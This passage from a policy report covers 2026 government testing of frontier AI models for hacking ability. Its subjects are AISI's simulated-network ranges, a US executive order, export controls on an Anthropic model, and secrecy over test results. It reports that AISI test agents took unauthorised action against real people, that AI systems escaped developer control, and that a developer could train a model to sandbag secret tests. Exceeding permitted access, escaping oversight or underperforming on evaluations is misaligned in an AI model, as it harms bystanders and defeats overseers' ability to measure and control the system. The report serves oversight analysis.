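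There is less evidence that government tests affect release dates. The best example of a company limiting a release came from OpenAI's own tests. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking in the company's risk policy. A model at this level can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on them. On 1 September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's release. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards and later reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

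AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched the model with a "Critical" rating. AISI later said its results supported that rating. The results may have influenced the rating or the safeguards if OpenAI saw them in time, but there is no sign that they delayed the launch. The public learned about the test on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

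The results meet the modest standard of being able to affect decisions. Companies could use them to fix safeguards, and the NCSC could use them to advise the public.

### The limits of testing before release

Testers may underestimate a model because they don't know the best way to use it. AISI spent two weeks improving the supporting software around one leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by almost 10 percentage points. With the improved software, the model could also match a typical earlier score using about 13 percent of the tokens. Testers may have only a few days with a model before its release, while criminals have months afterwards to make such improvements.

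A developer can also change the model after the test. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but one took over The Last Ones twice as often as the other and completed a range that the other couldn't. A company could therefore report a test truthfully and still release a more capable model than the one tested. To avoid this, the institutes would have to test the final version or repeat their tests after each large update.

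Testing a model with its safeguards switched off shows what it could do for someone who bypasses them. These tests are valuable because AISI usually finds a way to bypass safeguards, but they overstate what an ordinary user can do with the public version. The Zero Energy results can be interpreted only alongside a separate estimate of how hard OpenAI's safeguards are to defeat, and nobody can combine the two into a reliable probability of an attack.

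Another gap in the tests is the behaviour of defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues that hacking tests should include people or systems that actively fight back. AISI has been planning to add them since at least April 2026, but Zero Energy had only automated protection. A security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours and cut off its access, but it might also be asleep or busy with several other attacks.

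Even a realistic test can't predict how many people will misuse a model. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, noted that sceptics often argue that GPT-5.5 had similar hacking scores but its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a fair reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of damage, but a weaker reason to dismiss the ability itself, since safeguards may have stopped some attackers and others may not yet have learned to use it.

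Making tests more realistic can make them more dangerous. AISI gave agents live internet access in a July 2026 range test so that they could find tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and for weaker safeguards. Tighter controls are reasonable after such an incident, but a model tested without internet access may perform worse than it would for a real criminal.

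AISI's tests are also quickly becoming too easy for the best models. It designed Zero Energy to challenge models that could already beat The Last Ones, but two of the first three models it tested solved it in every completed run. AISI plans to try other companies' models on the range and can still compare how fast and cheaply they succeed. But it will need a harder test to find the limits of the best model, and Zero Energy took five months to build.

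## April to November 2026: US frontier testing moves toward the NSA and the White House

At the start of April 2026, the Commerce Department's CAISI led the US government's unclassified testing of new AI models. By November, the director of the NSA was responsible for deciding which models called for an early government review, and some CAISI officials were informally reporting to the White House. The change followed the arrival of a model unusually good at hacking, but CAISI was also short of money and had trouble keeping a director.

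### Mythos and the search for a director

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says Mythos was part of the reason for the executive order Trump signed in June.

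Some security experts thought the alarm was overdone. In Tech Policy Press' *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but "not the unbeatable cyber God" people took it for. He partly blamed Anthropic, which he said had played up the model's abilities. AISI's results partly support him, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the same simulated network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. But a second model with similar skills was hardly a reason for the government to worry less.

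CAISI was poorly placed to lead the response because its leadership kept changing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the center hired a new director in April and the government fired him within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told reporters everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman then became acting head while remaining director of NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

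White House officials may have been helping to run CAISI since the spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that, around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the center. If the report is right, the White House became involved in CAISI before Trump gave the NSA its new role.

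### Executive Order 14409

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the testing in that draft as mandatory. Trump dropped the draft in May, saying it could stifle innovation. The Brennan Center cites press reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to wait and stopped objecting once the review was cut to 30 days. Trump signed the shorter, voluntary version on 2 June without the usual ceremony.

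Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of designing the new system. The Commerce Department, through NIST, had only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, that civilian institute had dealt with the companies, and the security agencies had sent it their results. Trump left CAISI's testing agreements in place but gave the new and more consequential decisions to others.

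Testing surely moved toward the NSA partly because the tests were to be classified and concerned hacking, the agency's speciality. The weakness of the civilian agencies probably also contributed. The Brennan Center reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, while the NSA had largely escaped deep cuts. CAISI had a temporary director, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little expertise in AI. The NSA may therefore have been the only agency in the group that could start quickly.

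### How a model would go through the order

Suppose an American company is finishing a model called Heron and wants to take part. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, lets the company approach the government while Heron is still in development. Officials then measure Heron's hacking ability with classified tests. They might put it in a simulated network, as AISI does, but the tasks aren't public. The government can share its assessment with the company "as appropriate".

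The NSA director then decides whether Heron is a "covered frontier model", meaning its hacking ability is above a threshold. The director must consult Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials, but doesn't need their agreement. If Heron falls below the threshold, the company has nothing more to do under the order.

If Heron is above the threshold, the company gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other chosen organisations, which the order calls "trusted partners". If those partners are due to receive Heron on 1 March 2027, officials could get it from 30 January. The agreement must protect the company's trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. Trump did not specify what officials should do with the model during that time, although the obvious use is to find software flaws with it and fix them.

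The company and the government choose the trusted partners together, and Trump set no criteria for them. Elsewhere in the order, he told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so such organisations are plausible candidates. A bank with early access to Heron could look for flaws in its payment software before criminals had an equally good model.

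The public release comes last, and the order has no rules for it. The 30-day period comes before release to the partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that many press reports wrongly described a 30-day review before public release. The partners' early access has no fixed end, so in theory the company and the government could agree to keep Heron among a few favoured organisations for years.

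The order also has no procedure for resolving disagreements. If officials find something alarming on day 29, the company could apparently release Heron anyway, because the order gives officials no power to stop it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government had other ways to stop a release.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted model Mythos 5. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to prevent misuse for hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control office ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models, including those on its own staff. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities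 in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks, and that defenders routinely did them. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

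A flaw in the safeguards was a weak reason on its own for withdrawing a model, because by the end of 2025 AISI had found a jailbreak for every system it had tested. Officials may have thought that Fable 5's hacking ability made the flaw more serious, or they may have had secret evidence. Politics may also have played a part, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models. The Brennan Center notes suspicions that this dispute contributed to the shutdown, but the administration's allies deny that it did.

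The legal basis was doubtful too. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from any country.

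Commerce also had to treat using a chatbot as a kind of export. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Commerce could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy. This does happen, but under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology isn't the same as releasing it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

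Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 on 1 July, but Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated in private, so other companies learned little about how to avoid similar controls.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the June order and the export controls together as a step in the securitisation of frontier AI. That description fits the controls much better than the order. Officials used a secret letter to remove a commercial product worldwide in one evening and gave the public very little evidence of a threat. Lutnick and his British counterpart did nothing comparable when they renamed the institutes in 2025.

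### Whether the framework is voluntary

The framework is voluntary in the narrow legal sense that a company breaks no law by ignoring it. Trump wrote that the order's section on frontier models did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security adds that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it.

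Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the system amounts to licensing in practice. He made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), and more briefly in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare. On 12 June the government showed that it could take a model off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. In Conner's view, none of these steps creates a licensing system by itself, but together they leave companies waiting for permission, because companies have seen what can happen to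 one that resists.

Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) describes a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations on their early-access lists. The White House told CNBC that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, also notes the administration's emphasis on voluntary cooperation, which it presents as a balance between American leadership in AI and the protection of critical infrastructure.

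Conner is right about how GPT-5.6 reached the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to open access quickly. It is less certain that fear of export controls made OpenAI agree. The controls on Anthropic weren't a penalty for skipping the review, because agencies had not yet designed it. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. One of its executives had told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations for advanced systems. Just Security argues that large developers can benefit from such reviews, since government approval makes them look responsible and may keep out smaller competitors.

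The word "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because an ordinary licensing system has published standards and usually some way to appeal. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, agencies had finished the framework by its deadline. But the administration kept the text secret. Conner warns that a president could use this discretion to give early access to one political party and refuse it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, and Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in a similar way.

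If companies really are free to refuse, the system has the opposite problem. A major developer could decline to take part and leave a gap, as the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Atlantic Council wants Congress to settle the matter by law. Under its proposal, officials would have to put their evidence of harm in writing before suspending a widely used model, and they would have to send that evidence to the relevant committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless they had new evidence.

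### Risks other than hacking

Hacking is the only ability that can make a model "covered". The order has no threshold for biological or chemical weapons, or for loss of control. A specialised biology model that could help someone design a pathogen but couldn't break into a computer wouldn't be covered. This matters less for general models, since those that excel at hacking will often be good at science too. Officials could also use their 30 days to test a covered model for other dangers, though the order doesn't tell them to.

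HSF Kramer says the framework concerns advanced hacking "and other national-security concerns", so the secret text may go further than the order. If it doesn't, American testing for biological and chemical risks still depends on the agreements between companies and the Commerce Department's center. The center is still active in this area and, according to NIST, has asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

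Trump dealt with loss of control mainly by relying on the companies. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which he signed three days after the order, calls for "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" AI, but it applies only to AI that the security agencies adopt. In September, after AI systems had escaped their developers' control, he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would check that companies kept to the pact. Trump had also asked his outside science advisers for a report on AI risks.

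### The new name and the move toward the White House

The pact and the center's new name both date from early autumn. On 29 September the White House presented the industry agreement and an executive order on "super intelligence", and Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes technology executives gathering to sign the agreement.

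The center then seems to have changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI without a separate announcement. Reuters was using the new name by 12 October. The rest of the government also adopted the term "super intelligence", although *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts considered it more aspirational than accurate. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the center's work from its new name.

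The changes in who supervised the center mattered more. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. The same month, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press quoted two former officials as saying that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still belonged to Commerce, and it is unclear whether the three officials had formally moved.

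The complaint about coordination is believable, because in June one part of the Commerce Department had an agreement to test Anthropic's models while another part was forcing Anthropic to withdraw them. But if Kratsios and Cairncross had been co-managing the center since April, they could already have helped with that problem.

### Independence and influence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Outsiders know about the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy test only because AISI published the error. A similar mistake in a classified test could affect decisions for a long time before anyone noticed.

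The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, since its own hackers could use a month with the world's best hacking model. That doesn't mean the director would misjudge a model on purpose, but the agency's role in early encryption standards is a good reason to want a second opinion.

The federation proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the NSA's standards. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from the AI companies they would assess. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. They could still find technical errors. The federation would leave the final decision with the government and have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

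The Atlantic Council would go further and make the Commerce Department's center the lead evaluator, because the center's agreements with companies are public. But it sees a risk in this arrangement, because companies might disclose less to the center if their disclosures could lead to the withdrawal of their models.

Critics of moving the center's officials closer to the White House told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argued that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. There is a fairly good case that it would give the center more influence. The order gives the center no direct part in deciding which models are covered, but Kratsios and Cairncross are among the people the NSA director must consult. An official who works for them could bring a test result into that discussion much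 faster than one at NIST.

That influence would belong to a few officials and last only as long as their bosses wanted to hear from them. It would be hardest to use when a finding was inconvenient to the President. The center's allocation was still $10 million a year in November, and any large increase would have to come from Congress.

### The budget and the House bill

The Associated Press puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Trump's order added no money, so agencies have to carry it out with their existing funds. The funding gap helps explain why the center was easy to bypass, since testing a single advanced model can take weeks of work by people who could earn far more at AI companies.

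On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously to write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that California Republican Jay Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. That would double the center's budget but leave it at about a quarter of AISI's. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which would have given the center a larger budget than AISI. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

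The bill would give the center its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the old abbreviation. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) also defines "foreign adversary" and "intelligence community", so Congress expected security work to remain part of the center's job. A law would make the center harder for a future Commerce Secretary to abolish or redirect, but it wouldn't guarantee funding, because Congress authorises spending and provides the money in separate bills. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine the center's legal status with limits on state AI laws, which are much more contentious.

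## June to November 2026: what the public was told about government tests

In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The center still released two reports on Chinese models in July, but no known assessment has followed them. Britain's AISI kept publishing throughout the year, and by the autumn its reports were the only public source of government findings on new American models.

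### The instruction to CAISI

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* first reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which says the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid worry that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models privately and work with other agencies.

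The instruction isn't public, and accounts differ on how permanent it was. Gizmodo describes a pause, while *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an order to stop. In early August, the White House said the new testing framework was finished. If officials only wanted CAISI to wait for the framework, the pause should have ended then, but there is no sign that it did.

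Danger may not have been the only motive. The *Journal* called the executive order a win for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. People who had just won control of frontier testing had an interest in keeping a rival office from publishing its own findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department had already removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, before the order, without explanation.

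### What has appeared since

A month after the halt, CAISI completed a full report on an open-weight Chinese model. The 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the benchmarks, the settings and the weaknesses of the model's safeguards. It also gives scores for three American models. On ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks later used for Kimi K3, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent. So CAISI could still publish results for American models when it used them as a comparison for a Chinese one.

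Two weeks later, NIST disclosed less in its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI. The text compares the Chinese model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without identifying them, and gives only their average results. On AISI's simulated company network, for example, the U.S. models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research. That was slightly too broad, because the center, by then called CAISSI, was still working on guidance for testers, and Scale AI had just released a chemistry benchmark through their partnership. But the center seems to have published no new model assessments. In late November its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, still showed the GLM-5.2 report as its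 news, though this is weak evidence by itself because the page had also left out the later Kimi K3 assessment.

The June instruction largely formalized existing practice. The American institute never published most of its evaluations, and it had released little about American models for some time. Its last known detailed report on an American model was the joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Its later reports covered DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST says CAISI evaluated in April 2026.

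The center's limited funding and staff partly explain why it publishes fewer reports. Transformer puts the center's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, and says AISI has more than three times as many staff. But a small team wouldn't normally stop publishing altogether a few weeks after finishing a long report.

NIST opened a new public testing platform that summer, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which Kelley (2026) reported on 27 July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Developers can have their models graded on data the models have never seen, so a model can't score well just because its training included the answers. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, describes a first round about analysing images in fields such as quantum science.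 The platform is useful for judging ordinary performance, but it doesn't replace CAISI's reports on hacking, biological risk or safeguards, and a company that uses it doesn't learn whether the NSA considers its model dangerous.

### Questions from Congress

In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt later, to August. Budd also supported the NSA's new role, so support for publishing wasn't confined to critics of the security mandate. He argued on grounds of competition and security that outside researchers build on such findings, and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

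On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask what standards the government used to restrict a model, which agencies decided, how a company could contest a decision and whether outside experts could take part in the testing (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also argued that business customers may choose a Chinese model if they can't predict when the government will cut off an American one. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

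Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, although under Trump's AI Action Plan it was supposed to test for them and publish as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 report supports this complaint, since it covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking but has no results on censorship. If the halt caused this omission, the administration lost some of the work it had asked for.

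Lawmakers had little power to force an answer. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quotes a letter that Zoe Lofgren, their senior member, sent Lutnick on 16 October. She wrote that the Commerce Department had not produced "a single responsive document" or formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covered the whole department, so its silence about CAISI may reflect a general refusal to answer the opposition more than special sensitivity about AI.

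### The secret framework

The framework that CAISI was supposedly waiting for is also secret. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had announced the framework's completion on 3 August without releasing the document, the measures it uses or the date when companies would start using it.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and, in September, reached an agreement with the administration. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had since written to say it would not produce key documents after all.

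Some of this material deserves protection, because if the framework included the hacking tasks, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. But a document about procedure also has to cover who decides, how long a decision takes and what a company can do if it disagrees. Companies that take part need to know those things, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from reading them.

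### The integrity policy

On 19 August the Commerce Department also weakened its rules against political interference in science. It dropped the January 2025 policy's commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering findings, along with a provision for independent review of scientific work (Senate Banking Committee, letter to Lutnick, 2026).

The change was probably unrelated to AI. It came a day after the Census Bureau, another part of the department, published a widely criticised report on voting by noncitizens, and the banking letter and a letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) both focus on official statistics. But Wyden names NIST, which includes CAISI, among the agencies he is worried about.

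The old policy didn't prevent the June halt, which came ten weeks before the policy changed. Losing it may matter more in a case that nobody hears about. If an official asked a scientist to soften a finding about a favoured company's model, the scientist could once have pointed to the department's written promise not to allow it. That promise would have been useful with some of the center's staff informally reporting to the White House.

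### What AISI published

AISI's blog lists 19 posts dated between 8 June and 26 October 2026. A few announce partnerships, but most describe research, including a comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills, a study of cheating in AISI's own tests, and two studies of AI tools for biology. AISI also released free software, including Transect, which helps testers follow what an AI agent did during a long task, and optstop, which shows them when they have run a test enough times.

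AISI also published accounts of its own failures. After its agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a July test, it released an incident report, a description of the security changes it had made and, in October, a study of why the model had behaved that way. AISI would probably have published less if it had been under orders to look competent.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still withholds a good deal of what it learns from testing. Its July post on open-weight models drew on internal tests from 2025, so some results stay private for months. Its *Trends Report* gives general results for biology without ranking the models. Many of the safeguard flaws AISI finds become public only in system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and how it was tested. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and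 Fable each listed several flaws that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had.

Publishing test results in system cards lets the company repair a flaw before anyone reads about it. But the company also writes the card, so it can put AISI's worst finding in a single sentence on a late page or leave it out, and readers have no separate AISI report to check the card against. The cards don't mention CAISI. It may have found nothing, or it may have found flaws that neither it nor the companies chose to disclose.

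The table summarises what each institute made public about its own tests. "Recommendations" includes general advice, because neither institute has publicly advised a company for or against releasing a particular model.

| Institute and period | Model names | Methods | Scores | Safeguard flaws | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, except biology | Yes, for Claude | Little |
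| UK, 2025 | Some | Yes | Mostly as general trends | Mostly in general terms | General advice to developers |
| UK, 2026 | Yes, for hacking | Yes | Yes, for hacking | Some, often in system cards | General advice to developers and defenders |
| US, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Claude | Little |
| US, 2025 to May 2026 | Yes, mainly Chinese models | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for Chinese models | General advice to testers |
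| US, June and July 2026 | Chinese models and some American ones | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for Chinese models | None known |
| US, August to November 2026 | None known | None known | None known | None known | Draft advice to testers |

Britain told the public less specific things about its tests in 2025 and became more specific again in 2026, under the same security mandate and name, so the mandate is a poor explanation for how much an institute publishes.

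### A reader's view of o1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and on 18 December the two institutes published their joint report, which covered hacking, biology and software development. A hospital employee who wanted to know whether o1 would help criminals could see how many hacking challenges it had solved, how other named models had done on the same ones, and how many attempts each had been given. The report also included the American results on laboratory questions and the institutes' doubts, including the trouble o1 had with its tools.

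The report gave two different figures for one of AISI's hacking scores, so a careful reader could catch the mistake. It didn't include AISI's biology results or show how easily o1's safeguards would break, since the institutes had tested only Claude's. Its main conclusion, that o1 wasn't capable of skilled hacking on its own, was still clear enough.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026 and gave it the company's highest rating for hacking risk. About two weeks later AISI published its results from Zero Energy, the simulated company network that the model had taken over in all 12 runs. AISI described how it had built the network, how long an attack took and what it cost, and explained that a badly configured router had given the model an easier way in. Zero Energy was a more realistic hacking test than any in the o1 report, and the results came out about as quickly.

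Readers could find nothing comparable from the American government. No agency is known to have said whether GPT-6.2 Astra was a "covered frontier model", whether officials used the 30 days of early access allowed under the June order, or what they found if they did. AISI's report dealt only with hacking, so readers had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of biological risk and of how well the safeguards held.

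In 2024 two governments tested the same model with different methods and published their results side by side. By 2026 one of them had stopped publishing its results, and the models being tested were far more dangerous. A hospital could still get a good warning about hacking, but only because another country's institute had tested the model and chosen to publish its findings.

### What the reasons for secrecy justify

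Governments withhold test results because the details are dangerous, a company's information is confidential, or the material is classified. Officials often describe all three reasons as "national security", although the three justify quite different amounts of secrecy.

The best reason for withholding test results is that some details are dangerous to publish, but this reason also covers the least material. AISI shouldn't publish a working jailbreak for a model that millions of people use, or the biology questions on which a model gave answers useful to a terrorist. But it can say that the jailbreak exists, how long an expert took to find it and whether the company has fixed it. CAISI took a similar approach with GLM-5.2, reporting that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did but keeping the questions private.

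The danger of helping attackers does not explain the June halt well. After the halt, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, never refused to help in a test of building software attacks, a finding that could help a criminal choose a model. Yet it published no separate reports on closed American models, whose makers can watch for misuse and ban users. AISI had also already published hacking results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so CAISI's silence about those models kept little from attackers. CAISI might have found something more sensitive that AISI missed, but that would justify withholding that finding, not the whole series of reports.

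A company's need for confidentiality mostly justifies delaying the publication of test results. Before a launch, a competitor could benefit just from knowing that a model exists, and testers may see how the company built it. Much less needs protecting after the launch. A poor score is embarrassing for the company, but it is not a trade secret. However, both institutes depend on companies giving them access voluntarily. If AISI published every bad result over a developer's objections, the developer could stop sending it models, and the public would know less. This may be why so many of AISI's findings appear in system cards.

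Classification can justify keeping a whole test secret. If the NSA built one from a foreign hacking operation it had watched, for example, the tasks alone could reveal what it knew. The agency also has a fair case for keeping the exact threshold in the June order secret, since a developer could otherwise aim just below it. But CAISSI's published duties still cover unclassified evaluations, and officials need to give a reason other than classification for withholding those results. They might argue that many harmless results add up to something sensitive, but they haven't said so publicly.

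### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to publish a summary without the dangerous detail. Budd in effect asked for this, and AISI's reports show that it can work even for very capable models. But a summary can also be nearly useless. The American government's public report on the software flaws it discloses was a single page that omitted how many it had kept secret, and the Kimi K3 assessment shows how much information is lost when an average replaces a table of named models. A useful rule would require the summary to include the model, the kinds of test, the main results, the known faults in the tests and a reason for anything left out.

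Outside assessors with security clearance could check the parts that have to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres, including units of MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to check the NSA's standards. It compares the arrangement to the government's system for approving cloud services, in which outsiders check the product and officials decide. The checks would cost money and take time, and the government has a model for only 30 days. The public would be better informed only if the assessors could publish something, as the board that oversaw Huawei's testing centre in Britain did every year.

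Publishing criteria would have the fewest drawbacks, and very little about them is sensitive. The federation's proposal covers only the choice of trusted partners, but the five senators also wanted the government to explain how it distinguishes between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the company can fix, and an ability too dangerous to release. If such criteria had existed in June, Anthropic could at least have argued about which category Fable 5 belonged in. The public would know how officials are supposed to decide, but not what they found in a particular model.

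Confidential reports to legislators, such as the classified annex the senators requested, suit results that can't be made public. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, has also pressed the Treasury about oversight of unreleased models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). A few legislators with clearance could ask why the NSA had let a model through and cut the agency's budget if the answer was bad, but they couldn't tell a hospital what they had learned. Lofgren's experience suggests that asking politely won't produce such reports, so Congress would probably have to require them by law.

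Published criteria and a required summary would help the public most, and neither depends on giving outsiders access to secrets. Britain would also benefit from a required summary, because no known rule obliges AISI to publish its results, and ministers could tell it to stop publishing as easily as the White House told CAISI.

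## 2025 to 2026: loss-of-control work under a security mandate

Loss of control fits a security mandate less well than misuse does, because it involves no attacker. But AISI kept studying it after February 2025, and the British government provided new funding for outside research. The American government mostly left the risk to the companies, even after AI agents broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026. No national law in either country required companies to report those incidents.

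### A threat without an enemy

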